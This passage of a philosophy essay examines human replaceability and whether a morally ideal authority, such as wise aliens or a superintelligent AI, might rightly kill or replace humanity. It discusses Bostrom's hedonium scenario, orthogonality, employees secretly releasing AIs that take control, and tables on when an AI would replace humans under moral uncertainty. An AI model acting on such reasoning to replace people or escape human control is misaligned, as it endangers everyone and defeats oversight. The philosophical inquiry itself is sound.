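Cohen, who defended keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones, gives a reason to reject samples that doesn't depend on choosing the right function. He thought we should value some things as the particular things they are, and not only for the amount or kind of value they have. Philosophy, et cetera (2008), a philosophy blog, sets out his argument in steps that we can put like this:

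1. Anything valuable in itself deserves to be cherished.
2. To cherish something, we must have a reason to regret its destruction, whatever replaces it.
3. Someone who cares only about the amount of value has no such reason if the replacement is at least as valuable.
4. So we are right to favour valuable things that already exist.

His example is someone who happily gives up a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso. It would be strange to say that we will cherish a painting until something better comes along, though we can say that we will value it until then. The blog's author calls this the best objection to utilitarianism he has encountered, but he thinks a utilitarian can reject its first step. On that view, love for a particular painting or person may be good even though their value does not require it.

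MacAskill and Cohen would disagree about what we lose if someone destroys Michelangelo's *David* and keeps a perfect replica. If the value lies in the type, and the original and the replica are the same type, losing the original is no worse than losing the replica. Cohen would say we have lost the *David*. Similarly, even if a sample preserved every kind of person, it would not preserve the particular people who died.

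In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book containing Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) interprets Cohen's bias as extra value that a thing has because it exists. A replacement is then better only if its value exceeds the original's by more than this extra amount. Suppose the existence of each of the 4,000 people adds just 0.01 to the value of the world. Losing 3,960 of them removes an additional 39.6, about ten times the value that x/(x + 1) gives to all four types together. Similarity between people doesn't reduce this loss, because each person is a different individual.

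The bias doesn't forbid killing some people to save others. Philosophy, et cetera points out that Cohen's view allows sacrifices that benefit existing people, since they too are particular valuable things. Cohen can therefore oppose exchanging 3,960 people for ten new ones, but his view doesn't explain what is wrong with the survival lottery.

Bader also argues that our judgment of replacing someone can change once the replacement exists. Suppose an existing person's future is worth 40, and the person has an extra value of 10. Replacing them with someone whose future is worth 45 looks worse beforehand, because we would lose 50 and gain 45. But once the replacement exists, that person has extra value too. If it is also 10, we have lost 50 and gained 55, so we should now be glad of something we were right to oppose. Bader thinks that assigning people extra value is the wrong way to show they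 aren't replaceable, and that a more promising way is to say they have a status we must respect.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we should care about people and not just the value in their lives, but he doesn't think this shows that we should resist replacing them. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and lose it while acquiring another of hers that is just as special. You may value the dresses for their own sake and still have little to regret. Nebel also notes that we don't have a reason to preserve every valuable thing for as long as possible. Nobody needs to make a sandcastle permanent, and we are usually happy to trade one pleasant sensation for a better one.

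He himself proposes that we should preserve someone worth caring about because it is good for that person to survive. This explains why people differ from pleasant sensations, which matter for the sake of whoever has them. It also explains why a similar survivor can't take someone's place. If a woman dies and her identical twin lives, the twin's life may be just as good, but it isn't good for the woman who died. This seems the best reason to reject the idea that a sample is enough, and it applies even if the world would lose very little value.

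Nebel follows philosophers who deny that it can be better for someone to exist than never to exist, so caring about people for their own sake gives us no reason to create more of them. Variety could therefore matter when we choose whom to create. We could prefer a future with many kinds of lives without treating anyone alive as replaceable by someone similar.

Variety might also matter when we can't save everyone. Suppose a flood threatens 4,000 people of four types, and the only ark has forty places. One type has 3,970 members, and the other three have ten each. If we take ten people of each type, all thirty members of the rare types survive, while each member of the common type has about a one in 400 chance. A lottery would give everyone a one in 100 chance, but there would be about a 90 per cent chance that no member of any given rare type survived. Each of the 3,970 could fairly ask why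 they should give up three-quarters of their chance of survival to make the group of survivors more varied.

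## An impartial authority that does what is objectively right

Suppose an authority far wiser than we are decided who survives, and that it knew the moral truth and always acted on it. If that truth permits the loss of some people, or of everyone, the authority would carry out that loss without hesitating, even though it might seem to be the best protector humanity could have.

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are much better than us at running peaceful societies. At first they only want to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our customs. Then they study our history and decide that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Some humans would collaborate with them and others would resist. Williams thought that people who try to judge humanity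 from an entirely impartial standpoint couldn't rule out such a conclusion and would then face the question "Which side are you on?", though he didn't claim that wise aliens would have to reach it.

### Williams's defence of siding with humanity

Williams sided with the resisters. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. They are important to us, and we needn't claim more than that when we give them special consideration. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how intelligent they are.

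Williams rejected Peter Singer's comparison of speciesism with racism. He pointed out that racists who had to justify themselves rarely thought skin colour was reason enough, so they invented further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence. But "it's a human being" does seem to work as a reason on its own. Williams admitted that this doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice, but he thought his critics' criterion was no better justified. Suppose we protect persons because they are self-aware and can reason. If these abilities matter because we value them, being human can matter for the same reason. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, we are again assuming a cosmic scale of importance.

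The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams compared to the loyalty of Basques who defend their culture. Unlike appeals to mental abilities, this appeal covers every human.

But loyalty to a group doesn't guarantee much to each member. A general may send a regiment to certain death out of loyalty to his country. Loyalty to humanity also gives reasons only to humans, not to the aliens, so Williams's argument might justify fighting back without showing that the aliens had done anything wrong.

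A moral realist can accept Williams's loyalty to humanity, but not his rejection of a higher authority that could judge human values. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams and points out that if some reasons hold regardless of what we want, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. It might then be objectively right for us to resist and objectively right for the aliens to continue. This is consistent in the same way as objective egoism, though it sounds strange.

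### Singer's and Savulescu's replies

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and is equally concerned about all of it. Williams thought that anyone who really took in that much suffering would find it an unbearable nightmare and would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu answered that the observer would take in happiness too, so destroying the planet would make sense only if there were more suffering than happiness.

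Grau defends Williams with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death, and Alyosha says he wouldn't. Grau thinks that a decent person who felt all the world's suffering might likewise find that no amount of pleasure made up for it. Perhaps they would, but people overwhelmed by grief aren't usually good judges of whether other people's lives are worth living, so this mainly shows that no human could serve as the observer.

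Singer answered Williams's final question, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no other way to prevent much greater misery and injustice. But if that were true, he believed we should overcome our instinct to side with our own species.

This is a consistent position, and anyone who thinks that only the best outcome is permissible has to accept it. What it would mean in practice is less clear, because we would have to take the aliens' word that we couldn't be reformed, and they might be mistaken or lying in ways we weren't clever enough to notice. Even someone who agrees with Singer should therefore demand extraordinary evidence before giving up.

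Savulescu thinks that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on genes or the ability to interbreed. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species isn't what we care about. Grau replies that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense, which is much older than genetics and is the sense that matters here. That is a good reply, but then it is less clear who counts as human. If neighbours made of silicon can be human because they share our lives, perhaps a friendly alien or a digital mind could be too.

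Savulescu thinks we could be justified in resisting aliens who wanted to kill us, but he appeals to self-interest, which he treats as a source of reasons separate from morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Self-interest also can't justify some acts of resistance, such as a childless woman of ninety risking her life to defend other people's grandchildren.

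Savulescu thinks moral status comes in degrees, and he accepts that this gives smarter people more of a right to live. Aliens who applied this view could rank humans against each other before comparing any of us with themselves. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, which he later wrote with two colleagues, argues that partiality for humanity, if we can defend it at all, can at most limit how far we should enhance ourselves.

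A principle that also applies to the aliens would protect us from them. If it is wrong for anyone to kill innocent people, aliens who always do what is right won't kill us, even if they are correct that the universe would be better without us. Singer can't give this answer because he judges acts by their results, but a Kantian can, without appealing to loyalty to our species.

### Bostrom's two proposals

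Some people hope to build an authority that is wiser than we are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered which goals we should give an AI that greatly exceeded human abilities in almost every field. One of his proposals was to tell it to do what is morally right, and leave it to work out what that is. People have made terrible moral mistakes in the past and are probably making some now, so an AI that wouldn't be stuck with our present opinions has some appeal.

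His other proposal was that the AI should do what humanity would want on reflection (roughly, if we knew more and had thought for longer), provided that this was morally permissible. Morality would then limit the AI's choices without determining all of them. For example, if it were permissible either to fill the galaxies with happy minds or to leave them alone, the AI could do whichever we preferred.

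Bostrom pointed out that an AI that does what is right could kill us. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that an act is right only if no other act would lead to a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then have to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains aren't the most efficient arrangement, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

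Limiting the AI to permissible acts wouldn't save us in this case. Under hedonistic utilitarianism as Bostrom defined it, the best act is the only permissible one, so the AI couldn't choose a different act to give us what we wanted. His second proposal is safer than the first only if morality sometimes lets us do less than the best.

Bostrom therefore suggested a compromise: the AI would convert everything except a small reserve, such as the Milky Way. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, and humans and other animals could live in ours for billions of years. He said he was inclined to prefer this option. He recognized that it would mean not always putting morality first, but thought someone could choose it and still give morality great weight.

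### Could the reserve itself be a great wrong?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disagreed in his blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He imagined Bostrom finishing the programming and choosing between converting everything and sparing the Milky Way as a reserve. The other galaxies will be the same either way, so only what happens in ours matters to the decision. Häggström supposed that 10²⁴ beings could thrive in the reserve, whereas converting it would allow 10⁴⁵ beings to live there, each even happier. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the reserve would be far worse than all the wrong anyone has ever done on Earth.

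Bostrom called the loss small as a fraction of the whole. Häggström compared this to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. The comparison is effective against a utilitarian, who should care about how much welfare is lost rather than what share of the total it is.

But on a person-affecting view, keeping the reserve differs from murder because it would leave nobody worse off. Converting the Milky Way is closer to murder, since it would kill eight billion people who already exist, and they too are a tiny fraction of the beings involved. Häggström's objection therefore shows that Bostrom's compromise is indefensible if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, but it gives people who reject that theory no reason to feel guilty about the reserve.

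Häggström shared Bostrom's preference for keeping the reserve, but admitted that he didn't know what he would do if the choice were his. He also described a worse possibility for us, in which every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys and evolution has deluded us about our own happiness. The best possible world would then contain no sentient beings, and an AI that did what hedonistic utilitarianism required would exterminate them all without keeping a reserve.

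### Four premises for safety

Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to become good without us having to choose its goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligent AI would be better than us at ethical reasoning, as at everything else, so it would see that killing everyone to win at Go or make more paperclips is wrong.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, examines what would have to be true for this to work. If we want the AI to be safe for every human being, we need four premises:

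1. Some moral claims are objectively true.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones.
3. An agent that knows them will act on them.
4. They require it to protect every human being.

Häggström calls the first three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he is sceptical of it. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey leaned towards the first premise, though not always in the strong form needed here. Each further premise makes the conclusion less likely. If someone gave the first premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each later one the same chance assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all four being true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

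The third premise is hard to believe without a special reason. Suppose a Go-playing AI discovers that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. Häggström thinks it might well accept this as a fact and carry on, because it was built to win at Go. It also wouldn't normally choose to change its goal, because it would judge any change by how many games of Go it would win afterwards.

Bostrom's first proposal tries to avoid this problem by making moral rightness the AI's goal from the start. If engineers can do that, we needn't assume that moral knowledge motivates every intelligent agent. But we still need the fourth premise, and it becomes more important because the AI will reliably do whatever morality requires.

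The fourth premise also requires more than humanity's survival. An AI could protect the human species forever and still run Harris's survival lottery. Many of the practical objections to such policies depend on human error and carelessness. An AI that never made mistakes and could foresee everyone's behaviour might avoid these problems, so a utilitarian would have fewer reasons to object. A constraint on killing would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how likely the killer is to make a mistake.

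### Would a superintelligence be ethical automatically?

The most hopeful argument comes from Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, who gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent AIs will automatically be ethical. His argument, which uses assumptions that he thinks Bostrom should accept, goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can write out a complicated goal in full, so the AI has to learn what its goal means. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count.
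2. It learns by making its beliefs and aims fit together as well as possible.
3. They have to fit over time, which means cooperating with its own future versions.
4. Software can be copied and altered, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a descendant, or between its past self and the people who designed it.
5. The AI therefore takes its designers' aims into account, and then other people's, since there is no sharp line between these either.
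6. Making everyone's aims fit together is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

A paperclip maximizer that reasoned like this would realize that its designers wanted paperclips for holding paper together. It wouldn't turn everyone into paperclips, because then nobody would be left to use them.

The fifth step seems the weakest. You can understand why someone made you without wanting what they wanted. We know that evolution gave us sexual desire because it led to children, and many of us use contraception anyway. Petersen also admits that a simple goal might not need to be learned. If engineers could specify a paperclip down to the alloy and the size, an AI might maximize the number of paperclips without asking what they were for.

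Even if the argument succeeds, it may not make every human safe. Petersen's AI tries to fit together the goals of all creatures, and human goals could be a small share of these if there were trillions of digital minds. The AI would also have to handle conflicting goals. For example, a patient may need a heart that a healthy person wants to keep, and seeking the best overall fit doesn't obviously favour the healthy person.

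Häggström concludes more cautiously that if there is some chance that intelligence leads to moral behaviour, the danger from AI is smaller but doesn't disappear. Overall, he puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 10 per cent. This doesn't directly contradict Petersen's 30 per cent, since an AI that wasn't automatically ethical could still be safe if we designed it well.

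Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes "natural alignment", in which an AI shares our values because it has discovered the same moral truths. She considers this possible, but not if we force the AI to obey us, because she thinks it wouldn't willingly follow rules we used to suppress it. Another difficulty is that an AI might discover moral truths that differ from our current values. If slave owners had built a machine to find the moral truth, they wouldn't have liked what it found. We might be in their position, which is a reason both to want such a machine and to be nervous about it.

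### Utilitarians at AI companies

People can also act on what they think morality requires without waiting for an AI to discover it. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that utilitarians at AI companies are a danger to humanity. It starts from a point that Shulman and Bostrom also recognized, that total utilitarianism could favour giving AIs all our resources. Its controversial claims are that many influential people in the industry are utilitarians and that they might act on this conclusion.

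Some of the evidence is personal ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has attracted many utilitarians. For example, the chief executive of Anthropic shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations and now works at Anthropic. This shows that the movement has connections at the company, but not that the two agree about what is valuable.

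Quotations are better evidence of what someone thinks, though they don't all support the same conclusion. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, said that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK" for us to go extinct. But AI Frontiers classes him as an accelerationist who values intelligence more than welfare, not as a utilitarian. The utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued that we should hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which isn't the same as wanting humans to die out. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but as the essay acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

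The figures in the essay are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the essay cites no survey to support them. He thinks that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior to us, and about 5 per cent because it will be fitter to survive. Believing that AI will be morally superior doesn't make someone a utilitarian, since a Kantian could believe it too.

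AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. The main danger it describes is that they might risk it. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge of every part of society, and some employees believe this will deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness. They might secretly release AIs that could take control, and accept the risk to everyone else. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on the employees being confident enough in utilitarianism to ignore every other reason against releasing the AIs. The essay counts people as utilitarians even if they only lean heavily towards the theory, and many of them may have serious doubts.

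AI Frontiers also argues that letting a view most people reject guide AI development would be undemocratic. A moral realist can agree, even though unpopularity doesn't make a theory false. A doctor who is right about the best treatment still needs the patient's consent, and someone who knew the moral truth might likewise have no right to impose it on everyone else.

The essay instead recommends "Eigenism", the view that we should give more weight to others' welfare the more closely we are connected to them. This fits how most people feel about their children, but it doesn't protect everyone. Suppose we give each human full weight and each AI a thousandth as much. More than eight trillion AIs with lives as good as ours would then outweigh all eight billion of us. A hermit nobody knew would also count for less than a popular neighbour. A powerful AI that adopted the theory might be most closely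 connected to other AIs, and would then have most reason to favour them.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

An authority that hadn't yet found the moral truth, or a person who only leaned towards utilitarianism, would need a way to act on several moral theories at once. One approach is to average them. Petersen describes an AI design that averages possible goals, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one.

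Suppose an AI is equally confident in two theories. One is utilitarianism based on the total view, and the other is a ban on killing innocent people that gives no further instructions. The AI can kill all humans and replace them with happier digital minds, give humans a small reserve and the digital minds everything else, or leave all resources to humans. To put the theories on one scale, we can give each theory's best option 100 points and its worst option 0:

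| Option | Total view | Ban on killing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all humans | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Keep a small human reserve | 99.99 | 100 | 99.995 |
| Leave everything to humans | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The reserve is clearly the better option, because it loses almost no value on the total view and doesn't break the ban. On this scale, the AI would prefer replacement only if it were more than about 99.99 per cent sure of the total view.

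This result depends on treating the two theories as if they had equally much at stake. A utilitarian might object that the scale hides the size of the loss, which was 100 billion lives in the earlier example of a 0.01 per cent share for humans. We could measure the stakes in lives instead, and say that the ban makes killing one person as bad as losing some number of lives. Since the AI gives the theories equal credence, we can compare the stakes directly:

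| How bad one killing is on the ban | Killing 8 billion people | Cost of the reserve on the total view | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as losing 10 lives | 80 billion lives | 100 billion lives | Replacement |
| As bad as losing 100 lives | 800 billion lives | 100 billion lives | Reserve |

The two options are equally good if each killing counts as much as 12.5 lives. With Häggström's numbers, for a reserve as large as the Milky Way, each killing would have to count as much as about 10³⁵ lives before the reserve was better.

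Neither theory includes a way to convert one into the other. A supporter of the ban might say that no number of new lives could make up for a killing, which amounts to giving the ban infinite weight. The AI would then never replace us, even if it thought the ban had only a tiny chance of being correct. But the same reasoning would apply to any other absolute prohibition. If the AI thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that blood transfusions are absolutely wrong, it would have to close every blood bank.

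The AI could also avoid comparing the stakes by acting only on the theory it found most likely. If it became 51 per cent confident in the total view, it would kill everyone, even though it thought there was a 49 per cent chance that this was a terrible crime. It is hard to see how such an authority could deserve our trust.

Leaving everything to humans does worse than the reserve on any of these scales, as long as both theories get some weight, because neither option breaks the ban and the total view strongly favours the reserve. But suppose the digital minds already own all the food and electricity, and the AI can stop supplying humans with either. If the ban on killing doesn't cover letting people starve, this option gets 100 points from both theories and beats the reserve. To keep us alive, the AI would also have to give some weight to a theory on which people are entitled to be helped.
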